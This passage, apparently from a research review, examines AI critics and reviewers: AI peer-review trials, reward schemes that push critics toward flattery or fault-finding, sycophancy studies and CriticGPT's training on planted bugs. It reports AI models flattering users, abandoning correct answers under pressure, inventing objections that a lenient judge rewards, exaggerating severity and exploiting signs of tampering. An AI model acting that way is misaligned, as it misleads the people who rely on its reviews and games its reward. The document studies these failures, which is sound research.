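The *Nature*-family papers also came with a median of two supplementary files and, where the authors had shared their code, often many code files. Claude Opus 4.8 received only the manuscript and its figures, so it had less material to keep track of.

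How the claims were checked probably matters more. King and Worthington compared each review's claims with the manuscript, which can reveal when a reviewer calls something missing that is there, but not when a reviewer demands data that the field never publishes, as GPT-5.2 did with the particle physics paper. Kim and colleagues found that misjudging field norms was one of the three main causes of incorrect AI objections, so checking only against the manuscript would make AI reviewers look more accurate than a specialist would find them. On whether objections are true, Kim and colleagues' figures therefore deserve more weight, even though the models are older.

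Smaller comparisons have also disagreed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 manuscripts at the journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In another study they cite, two editors at a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who had written each review, and scored the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

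### A trial on 22,977 papers

The AI conference AAAI ran the largest trial so far, giving every main-track paper an AI review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under a dollar each. It examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

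Authors and committee members rated their agreement with statements about the reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for finding technical errors. They also scored higher for overemphasising minor issues, by 0.38 points, and for containing technical errors of their own, by 0.22. These ratings are opinions, and nobody checked the objections in the reviews. Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI, and chose whether to answer.

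Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. This may be partly because authors dislike reviews that recommend rejection, and the AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations.

Among committee members, 46.6% agreed the AI review had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed it had overlooked something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. The faults it found may have been real but too small to affect a decision, though some committee members may have given the review little weight.

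Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a model had planted in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors of significance (45%). The stage that checked for significance errors had caught 53% of them, so the final review left out some valid objections. The benchmark didn't measure false objections on clean papers, according to a survey of such benchmarks by Zubeldia and colleagues, so the full system may also have raised more false alarms.

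### Counterexamples to theorems

If a mathematical theorem says that something holds in every case, a reviewer can refute it with a single counterexample, which other people can check without trusting the reviewer. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, describes a search for such counterexamples to theorems in papers on the preprint server arXiv. Gehrunger and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model than any in the studies above, extract the papers' main theorems and look for counterexamples. They included a verification step and sorted the results by severity.

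| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear but the literal statement fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

To take an invented example, "every positive whole number has a smallest prime factor" fails for the number 1. This is an edge case, since any reader would see that the author meant numbers greater than 1. The counterexample is correct, but most authors would consider it a nitpick. In the older group, GPT-6.1 Sol found a counterexample in nearly two thirds of the papers, but only about one in eleven of those papers had a major error. So even a critic whose objections are all correct still has to judge how serious each one is. The study also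 can't show how many errors the model missed, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove a theorem.

The later figure of 1.5% is two papers out of 137. If the true rate had stayed at 6%, a sample of that size would contain two or fewer major errors only about 1% of the time, so the drop is probably real. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He also suggests more of the recent papers contain AI-written arguments, in which a model may have more trouble finding errors. Under either explanation, the errors left in new papers are increasingly the ones AI reviewers miss, so a critic could find fewer flaws each year without getting worse.

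## Which rewards push a critic toward flattery or fault-finding?

A critic that notices a possible flaw can report it or leave it out, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring choice more common. Small changes in the scoring can therefore make the same critic approve almost everything or object to almost everything.

### When does objecting pay?

Suppose that a true objection earns b points, a false one costs c points, and silence earns nothing. If an objection has probability p of being true, raising it earns on average

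p × b − (1 − p) × c

which is positive when

p > c / (b + c)

With b = 1 and c = 1, objecting raises the critic's expected reward whenever the objection is more likely true than false. With c = 3, the objection has to be at least 75% likely to be true. With c = 0, any objection with the slightest chance of being true is worth raising.

Imagine a critic that has thought of 15 possible objections to a paper. Two are 90% likely to be true, three are 40% likely, and ten are 5% likely. If b = 1, the critic does best as follows:

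| Penalty for a false objection (c) | Probability needed | Objections raised | Expected true objections | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15 | 3.5 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 5 | 3.0 | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 90% |
| 10 | 91% | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The critic has the same information about the paper in every row. With no penalty it behaves like a contrarian critic, and with a penalty of 10 it behaves like a sycophantic one, even though it gets no reward for praise. A developer can get an overly cautious critic to report more flaws by also deducting m points for each real flaw it leaves out, which lowers the threshold for reporting a flaw to c / (b + c + m).

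So far we have assumed that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it accepts false objections with probability f. If a critic gains b when an objection is accepted and loses c when it is rejected, an invented objection earns f × b − (1 − f) × c on average, which is positive when f exceeds c / (b + c). With b = c = 1, the critic loses an average of 0.2 points per invented objection if the judge accepts 40% of them, and gains 0.2 if the judge accepts 60%. With c = 0, the average is positive if the judge ever accepts an invented objection.

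A larger penalty deters invented objections, but it can also deter true ones, because judges reject some of those too. Suppose the critic gains b when the judge accepts an objection and loses c when the judge rejects it. If the judge accepts true objections with probability t, even a critic that is certain of a flaw gains on average by reporting it only when t exceeds c / (b + c). The penalty therefore has to be set so that c / (b + c) is between t and f, the probability that the judge accepts a false objection. If a judge accepts 30% of false objections and 80% of true ones, and b = 1, the penalty has to be between 0.43 and 4.

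Even expert judges may have a high f. When one scientist in Kim and colleagues' study rejected an objection, a second accepted it about two thirds of the time. If the first scientist had always been right, the second's f would be about 0.65, and the penalty would need to be nearly twice the reward. The true f is probably lower, because some of the first scientist's rejections must have been mistakes.

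### When the judge is the author

Suppose the person who wrote the work also scores the critique and gives g points for praise. An objection earns b points if the author concedes it and loses c points otherwise. Objecting then scores higher on average than praising only when the chance that the author concedes exceeds (c + g) / (b + c).

With b = c = 1 and g = 0.5, objecting has a higher expected reward than praising only if the author is more than 75% likely to concede the objection. If the author concedes only 60% of true objections, the critic does better by praising the work even when it is certain of a flaw. With g = 1, objecting never has a higher expected reward than praising. The critic also learns which faults authors are willing to admit, and these may not be the faults that matter most.

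Training can turn a modest preference for praise into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses an idealised form of reinforcement learning that multiplies the probability of each output by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a critic initially praises a flawed program in 20% of its critiques and correctly objects in the rest, and praise scores one point more. With β = 1, the share of praise rises to 40%, and with β = 2 it rises to 65%. False objections would become more common in the same way if they scored higher than approving sound work.

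To test the theory, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

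The paper also conjectures, without testing it, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. Someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. This fits the ratings of reviews at NeurIPS 2022, where authors gave lower ratings to reviews that recommended rejecting their papers.

### Do human raters prefer agreement?

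Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five AI assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it, than when the user made no such claim. A habit of pleasing the user can therefore produce either flattery or fault-finding.

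Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people chose. But no single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also preferred truthful responses.

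Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model partly on these comparisons, and it had a similar weakness. For the misconceptions that were hardest to recognise, 45% of the time it gave a higher score to a persuasive response that agreed with the user than to one that explained the mistake. Sycophantic feedback increased as Anthropic trained Claude 2 against this reward model. However, Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

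More recent work suggests that people prefer agreement less strongly than these results might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) distinguished agreeing with users who were right from agreeing with users who were wrong. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between responses, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from people in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

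When users made an invalid claim about morality or a personal dispute, the gap grew to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Whether ratings reward flattery can evidently depend on who the raters are and what they were asked to do.

AI judges, like human raters, can reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, it wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played down those values. The researchers had searched for values likely to increase sycophancy, so the result shows only that a well-meant scoring guide can encourage it. Putting a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by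 6.97 points across 14 models.

### Giving up a correct judgment

A critic can also raise a true objection and then abandon it when the author disagrees. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then gave each model another model's argument for a different answer. In one condition, the argument came as a reply from the user. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and chose between them.

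The models adopted the new answer 56.1% of the time when the user gave it in conversation and 43.6% of the time when they compared it with their first answer. When their first answer was right, they abandoned it 45% of the time in conversation and 31% of the time in the comparison.

Reasons often mattered less than wording. The bare reply "The answer should be C" succeeded 84.5% of the time. A formal reply that also gave no reasons, but asked the model to weigh the answer against its earlier analysis, succeeded 24.1% of the time. Some models may have taken the blunt version as an instruction to answer C. But authors who dislike a review can be just as blunt. If a developer lets them reply before the critic gives its final verdict, that verdict may mostly reflect how firmly they write. Kim and Khashabi recommend starting a new session and presenting both sides together.

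The same model can be both too sceptical and too quick to yield. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) tested models on short cases about cause and effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, rejected 60% of valid causal claims, while GPT-4-Turbo rejected none. On a separate set of cases, Chang challenged the models' answers whether or not they were right:

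| Model | Correct at first | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers changed | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 75.8% | 5.4% | 20.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 75.2% | 100% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 33.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 64.9% | 84.5% |

A critic that objects often may still abandon its objections, so developers need to measure the two tendencies separately. GPT-5.2 did best here, but on a third set of cases, about what would have happened under different circumstances, it answered "conditional" 92% of the time, including in many cases with a definite answer. A critic could learn to hedge like this if its training penalized wrong objections but not vague ones.

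### Does correcting one failure produce the other?

A critic may approve too much simply because it learned from the wrong examples. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) taught a small mathematics model to judge its own solutions by having it imitate about 5,000 examples with critiques by GPT-5. They then tried two kinds of reinforcement learning. One rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, and the other also rewarded critiques whose final verdict was right.

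| Training | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 98.8% | 11.4% |
| Reward for answers | 95.7% | 21.2% |
| Reward for answers and verdicts | 89.8% | 42.6% |

Rewarding verdicts doubled the share of wrong answers that the model caught, but it also made the model reject more correct ones, so part of the gain came from objecting more readily. We can estimate how much by assuming that the model's suspicion of right and wrong answers follows two overlapping bell curves. If the version in the second row had only lowered its threshold for objecting until it rejected as many correct answers as the version in the third, it would have caught about 36% of the wrong ones. By this rough estimate, about two thirds of the improvement came from a lower threshold and the rest from better judgment. The reward also credited correct verdicts reached for invented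 reasons, which matters especially in checking proofs.

Making a critic firmer has a similar drawback. A critic should keep a true objection when the author merely insists that the work is fine, but withdraw an objection when the author points to a passage that answers it. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured similar behaviours in four small open models, recording how often a model abandoned a right answer under mere disagreement and how often it corrected a wrong answer after seeing evidence.

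On one fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure reduced unjustified changes by 32.9 percentage points. But it also reduced justified corrections by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note, and by 48.9 when it came as the user's claim. Training the model to accept evidence had the opposite effect on a set of mathematics problems, raising justified corrections by 15.0 points and unjustified changes by 11.7.

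The trade-off can be avoided. On questions about obscure people and works, training the same model to resist pressure reduced unjustified changes by 41.9 points and increased justified corrections by about 10. When Ma and colleagues trained each model on both kinds of example together, both behaviours improved on three of the four datasets for Llama 3.1, but on only one for Qwen3, which had rarely given in to pressure before training.

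*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how readily models accept an answer from a user and from a source described as reliable, and its results also point to a trade-off between resisting users and accepting good information. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of users' correct suggestions. The paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, raised acceptance to between 64.8% and 79.6% while still reducing sycophancy.

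Room to reason may be part of the solution. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction when a limit on reply length cuts off a model's reasoning, but not when the model has enough room to reason. It also reports that, with enough room, challenging a model leads to more self-correction than sycophancy.

Better instructions can also reduce fault-finding without telling the critic to be lenient. In Jin and Chen's tests, asking for an explanation and a fix made GPT-4o reject many correct programs. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) describes an alternative in which the model lists everything the code must do and then checks each item, without having to propose a repair. This made the models less likely to find fault prematurely.

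### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of building one threshold into the critic, a developer can ask it to give a confidence for each objection and score that number. *Brier's rule*, which comes from weather forecasting, charges the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 if the objection is true and 0 if it is false. If the real probability is p, the average charge is

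p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The critic can't change the last term, so it minimises the charge by reporting q = p.

A more obvious rule would reward the critic for overstating its confidence. Under that rule, a critic that reports a probability q that an objection is true would earn q points if it is true and 1 − q if it is false. If the objection is 70% likely to be true, reporting 70% would earn 0.58 points on average, but claiming certainty would earn 0.70.

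Brier's rule on its own has an awkward consequence for critics. Every objection carries a charge, so a critic that can choose what to raise would do best by saying nothing. To avoid this, the developer can pay the critic for how much it improves on a report of zero confidence. A true objection then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a false one costs q². For an objection that is 70% likely to be true, the payments are:

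| Stated confidence | If true | If false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | +0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | +0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

A critic that honestly reports the probability p that an objection is true now earns p² on average, so an objection with a 5% chance of being true earns only 0.0025. The critic might still list many weak objections, but each would carry a low confidence, and readers could hide any below a threshold they choose.

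This rule works only as well as the judge who decides which objections are true. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true objections and 40% of false ones. An objection with a 10% chance of being true then has a 45% chance of being accepted, so the critic scores best by reporting 45%. The rule also ignores severity, so a critic could earn nearly full marks for a nitpick that is almost certainly true.

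### Where should a code reviewer set its threshold?

OpenAI's code reviewer, which Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025, is meant to take severity into account. They want its comments to maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is the cost that a correct comment prevents, C_human verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage from a wrong one. If we call these costs S, V and F, a comment is worth making when

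P(correct) > (V + F) / (S + F)

This is the earlier threshold with b = S − V and c = V + F. V appears in both because someone has to check the comment whether or not it is right.

Suppose an engineer needs 10 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The probability needed then depends on what the possible fault would cost if it stayed in the code:

| Possible fault | Cost if it stays | Probability needed |
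|---|---|---|
| Security hole | 600 minutes | 5% |
| Ordinary bug | 60 minutes | 38% |
| Confusing variable name | 8 minutes | Never worth raising |

Even a comment that is certainly correct isn't worth making if checking it takes more time than the problem would waste. A possible security hole is worth mentioning even at low confidence, so a critic can make weak objections look worth reading by exaggerating their severity.

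Another reason Trębacz and colleagues favoured precision over recall is that they expected engineers to stop using a noisy tool. Users can shift the balance with instructions, from reporting only the most critical problems to reporting as many as possible. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole codebase and could run programs.

Engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for those written by people. These figures don't measure the reviewer's precision, since an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. In a talk about the project, Trębacz recalled dismissing several comments and discovering only after an hour's investigation that the reviewer had been right. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI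 hired to evaluate comments found it hard to judge code that wasn't their own.

Trębacz suggests using such reactions as an additional training signal. This would draw on the judgment of people who know the code, but it could also reward comments that are easy to act on over those that matter. Code authors often use Codex to make the changes, so some may accept a comment without checking it carefully.

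Trębacz and colleagues tolerate more false alarms in checkers that score code during training, and the same formula supports this. Nobody has to read each objection, so V is close to zero, and a false alarm may only lower the reward for one of many attempts. If a missed bug still counts as 60 lost minutes but a false alarm counts as only 2, the threshold falls from 38% to about 3%. The checker can also receive extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended.

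False alarms during training still do harm if they repeatedly target the same harmless feature, because the model writing the code will learn to avoid that feature. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy an oversensitive checker may produce overly cautious or stylised work. They therefore use a separate training task for the reviewer whose output people read.

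## Do planted errors teach a critic to find real ones?

To reward true objections and penalise false ones, a developer has to know which are which. A developer who plants errors knows some of the real flaws in advance. OpenAI relied heavily on planted errors to train CriticGPT, and McAleese and colleagues describe each step.

### How contractors planted the bugs

The programs came from ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues kept answers that were at least half Python and had contractors add subtle bugs to them, as in the `n_lists` example. The contractors wrote an explanation of each bug as if they had just caught it in code review.

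The contractor then had an existing critic review the altered program three times. If the critic found the bug every time, the contractor was supposed to plant a trickier one. This rule mainly removes very easy bugs. A bug that the critic catches 95% of the time has a 14% chance of being kept, while one that it catches half the time has an 88% chance. OpenAI didn't enforce the rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for both researchers and critics to find. Twice during the project, contractors switched to a newer critic. As a result, many of the bugs had to get past an early version of CriticGPT and not just ChatGPT.

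Next, the same contractor rated four critiques of the altered program: three from models and the contractor's own explanation. Contractors tended to rate their own critique more highly than independent raters did, though they occasionally preferred a model's. OpenAI used these ratings to train the reward model for CriticGPT's reinforcement learning.

### Why a known bug makes ratings more consistent

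Critiques of an unaltered program are hard to rate. They may make obscure claims that are difficult to check, or they may all miss a serious bug that the rater also misses. Many programs have no serious bug, so the rater may end up choosing a critique for its style. A contractor who has just planted a bug can start by checking whether the critique mentions it, which is much easier.

Contractors agreed with each other more often on whether a critique had caught the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better overall when they had a description of a known bug.

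McAleese and colleagues trained critics without planted bugs. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs in an automated evaluation that used GPT-4 instead of human raters. McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a worse reward model. Another possible cause is that the unaltered programs had fewer serious bugs to learn from.

The known bug mainly made the ratings more reliable on recall. Training against false objections still depended on the contractor's judgment.

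### What CriticGPT caught

On programs with planted bugs, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the bugs than human reviewers did. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Other people could surely have done better. McAleese and colleagues think these contractors did worse than the models mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular Python libraries.

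This test favoured CriticGPT because it had trained on the same kind of bug. McAleese and colleagues therefore also tested on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made on its own and a contractor had already flagged. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time, with a margin of error of about six points, and to human critiques 62.8% of the time.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) attributes the preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's partly to fewer nitpicks and invented problems, so the preference alone doesn't show that CriticGPT found more bugs. Without the search method described below, CriticGPT's critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's on natural bugs, but ChatGPT had received much more training. When McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training,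 CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs. This comparison is the experiment's best evidence that practice on planted bugs helps a critic find real ones.

CriticGPT also found some problems outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer with the critique, and 24% of the time agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The gap somewhat exaggerates the critic's contribution, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, and its critique may have swayed the contractor.

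People still raised far fewer nitpicks and false objections than CriticGPT, and people working with CriticGPT fell in between. The programs were also short and didn't belong to a larger codebase. Trębacz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for practical deployment.

### Choosing how many objections to raise

After training, CriticGPT tended to write short, cautious critiques. McAleese and colleagues developed a search method, *Force Sampling Beam Search*, to get longer ones without retraining it. CriticGPT always quotes a passage before commenting on it, so a program can force it to raise another objection by inserting the symbols that open a quotation.

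The search begins by forcing a quotation and generating four possible continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces another quotation in each, and generates four continuations of both. After four rounds, it has produced 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques of varying length. It then picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

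The length modifier is a number that the developer chooses. Suppose, for example, that the search has produced these three critiques:

| Quoted passages | Reward model's score | Total with modifier 0 | Total with modifier 0.2 | Total with modifier 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The shortest critique wins with a modifier of 0, and the longest wins with 0.4. With 0.2, the middle one wins, because its two extra passages lower the reward model's score by 0.3 but the modifier adds 0.4. The modifier is the largest drop in the reward model's score that the developer will accept for one more objection.

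McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages. The longer critiques were more comprehensive but contained more nitpicks and false objections. McAleese and colleagues used the setting that averages four for CriticGPT's main results, but say they don't know which balance is best for checking ChatGPT's training data.

The modifier adds the same amount for a security hole as for an imaginary bug, so only the reward model's score filters out false objections. The search also can't make up for a weaker critic. With the same reward model, the search made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but never as precise as CriticGPT's.

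### Do planted bugs resemble natural ones?

The planted bugs in OpenAI's data were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to catch. Before the search lengthened its critiques, CriticGPT adapted to the planted bugs by learning to leave out many types of error that were rarer among them.

Older research on bug detectors shows how much the difference between planted and real bugs can matter. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) describes a small model trained to spot places where a programmer had used the wrong variable. Half the training programs were sound, and the other half had a randomly planted bug. The detector was almost perfect on new programs of the same kind. When real bugs from GitHub replaced the planted ones, it missed many of them because they looked different. Its recall fell by 56 percentage points, and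 its precision by only 7. When the researchers also added a realistic amount of sound code, precision fell to 3%, so almost all of its warnings were false alarms.

Today's language models have read a great deal of real code, so they may generalise better. But in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared planted and natural errors directly and found a similar weakness. They trained two critics from the same 4-billion-parameter model to detect answers that misquote a table or leave out part of it. One critic learned from natural errors in another model's answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelled passages from those answers, and the researchers selected a balanced set of passages with and without errors. The other learned from errors that a program had planted, for instance by swapping a value with one from the next row.

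The test used 3,600 passages, half with natural errors, from three models and three sets of questions. Yang and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The critic trained on natural errors scored 78%, up from 70% before training. A critic that claims an error in every passage would score 67% on this test, so the gain is more useful than it may seem. The critic trained on planted errors improved when it had seen the answering model or the set of questions in training. It did worse than the untrained model on financial tables and on answers by Llama 4 Scout.

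This comparison slightly favours the critic trained on natural errors. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also labelled the test passages, so that critic may have learned some of Claude's labelling habits. The effect is probably limited, since human annotators found about 93% of a sample of the test labels correct.

### When the planted error is an exact copy

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether planted errors give better results when they closely copy natural ones. They used small models that checked their own working in four-digit multiplication and simple Sudoku puzzles. They studied the mistakes that models made and wrote a program to plant similar ones. The program could exactly reproduce 99 of 100 multiplication mistakes that Gemma 3, a Google model, made if it had 10,000 tries at each.

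After training, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted multiplication mistakes but only 20% of natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted mistakes but only 8% of natural ones. The gap was smallest for Qwen2.5 on multiplication, where the rates were 100% and 78%.

A likely explanation is that the program planted errors at random steps, including steps that the model could easily do correctly. A natural error occurs at a step the model got wrong, and the model may get that step wrong again when it checks it. Indeed, when the models recognised a mistake but failed to correct it, they usually repeated it.

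A separate critic may not share the author's blind spots, so these results may understate how well critics in general can do. However, OpenAI started both CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same partly trained model, so they probably share some blind spots.

### Getting more natural bugs automatically

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant bugs that are more like the ones models make. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) does something similar for agents that repair code. One agent plants bugs and a second tries to fix them. The first agent's reward depends on how often the second succeeds, with a penalty for bugs whose success rate is very high or very low. This automates the idea behind OpenAI's three-tries rule. The code left by a failed repair also becomes a new exercise, so the second agent practises on its own mistakes.

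Another approach is to let bugs arise by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked an AI agent to add a feature to an existing program without breaking anything. Whenever the change made one of the program's tests fail, they had a new bug. For comparison, they also asked the agent to plant bugs deliberately.

They then gave models extra training on successful repairs of each kind of bug. A 32-billion-parameter model already fixed 49.9% of the real bugs in a standard test. Extra training on deliberate bugs left this score unchanged, while the same amount of training on accidental bugs raised it to 51.9%. But the gain is small, and when a 14-billion-parameter model was trained the same way on accidental bugs, its score fell from 41.1% to 40.4%. Repairing a bug also differs from finding one, because the repairing agent starts with a description of what goes wrong.

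The deliberate bugs might have worked better with different instructions. The prompt suggested certain types of bug, such as objects shared by mistake, which is the fault in `n_lists`. Many of the resulting bugs were of those types, so the prompt may partly explain their lack of variety.

### Signs of tampering

A critic can also do well on planted bugs by learning what edited work looks like. In OpenAI's training data, the altered answers averaged 396 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the unaltered ones 313, so an answer's length was a clue to whether it had a planted bug.

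To test whether such hints gave the bugs away, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models did poorly and larger ones did better, but a larger model could succeed either by noticing signs of editing or by finding the bug itself. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught about 54% of the planted bugs, so they weren't relying only on the signs it had learned.

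Errors planted by models can be more obvious than real ones. When Wu and colleagues asked language models to write realistic mistakes, the models often said they were making one, or made one that nobody would plausibly make. According to *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023), changing a program in several places to plant a bug can make the bug harder to repair but easier for a trained detector to notice.

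Planting an error in a chain of reasoning can also create a contradiction. Suppose a solution correctly finds that x = 7, and someone changes this to x = 9 but leaves the later steps alone. A critic can find the planted error by noticing that the later steps still use 7, without checking how the solution found x. If the author had made the mistake, the later steps would use 9.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, avoid this by planting an error in a logical argument and having a program recompute everything after it. For most types of error, the program also checks that the altered step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, because an edit can accidentally produce another valid step. They trained a model on 20,000 of these examples and tested it on finding errors in mathematical solutions. Its average score rose from 4.1 to 19.2 out of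 100, so some of the skill transferred, but the model was still poor at the new task.

For code, contractors could also make harmless edits to correct programs, such as renaming variables or reordering functions. The critic would then see edited programs with and without bugs, so signs of editing would no longer predict a bug.

### How many of the programs should be sound?

If nearly every program in training has a bug, a critic learns to expect one. Including clean controls teaches it that some work is sound. The right share can be worked out with Bayes' rule:

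odds of a bug after reading = odds before reading × (chance of the evidence if there is a bug) / (chance of the evidence if there isn't)

Suppose a critic sees something suspicious in 80% of flawed programs and 10% of sound ones. If it has learned how common bugs are in its training data, it should reach these conclusions:

| Flawed programs in training | Chance of a bug if something looks suspicious | Chance of a bug if nothing does |
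|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 81% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 5% | 30% | 1% |

If the reward for a correct objection equals the penalty for a wrong one, objecting increases the critic's expected reward when a bug is more likely than not. In the top row, the critic does best by objecting to every program, inventing a reason when it has seen nothing wrong. In the middle rows, it objects only when something looks suspicious. In the bottom row, it never objects, so too many clean controls can produce a critic that approves everything.

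Adding clean controls therefore works much like raising the penalty for false objections. Reducing the flawed share from 50% to 20% cuts the odds of a bug from 1 to 1/4, which has the same effect on when objecting is worthwhile as quadrupling the penalty. A developer who wants the critic to learn from plenty of bugs can keep the flawed share at 50% and raise the penalty instead.

The critic's confidence that a program is flawed will still be too high if bugs are rarer in practice than in training. Suppose half the programs it trained on were flawed, but only 5% of those it now reviews are. If the critic states its confidence as a number, the developer can correct it by converting it to odds and dividing by 19, the ratio of sound programs to flawed ones among those under review. A confidence of 89% then becomes 30%.

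He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev tested the effect of adding sound code. They first trained their detector on equal numbers of sound and buggy functions, then in some versions trained it further on a set with about 190 sound functions for each buggy one. On real code, it found wrong-variable bugs as follows:

| Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced set with planted bugs | 3% | 35% |
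| The same, then mostly sound code with planted bugs | 36% | 6% |
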